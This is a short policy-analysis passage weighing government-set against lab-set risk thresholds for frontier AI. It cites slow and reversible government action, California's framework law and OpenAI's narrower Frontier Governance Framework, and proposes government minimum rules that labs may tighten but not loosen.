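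One argument against having governments set the levels is that they act slowly. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in February 2026 and again in April, while the US government took more than ten months longer than planned to replace one policy on biology. Governments can also weaken a definition or drop it suddenly. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI on his first day in office, and the White House ordered the replacement of the 2024 biology policy the day before it was due to take effect. One country's levels don't bind developers elsewhere. Regulators also need something they can measure, so they may fall back on computing power or secret tests, both of which have drawbacks.

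Legal penalties can also make labs promise less. California requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so a broad promise creates more legal risk than a narrow one. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for that law, a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework largely covers models deployed externally and lacks, for example, the duty to halt development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, but a regulator has less power to enforce that document.

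Governments could avoid some of these problems by setting only minimum rules on the harms every charter must cover, the levels at which a developer must stop and show its safeguards, and who may grant an exception. Labs would still write the tests and could set stricter rules. They could tighten a definition the same day they found a gap in it, but would need a regulator's agreement to loosen one.
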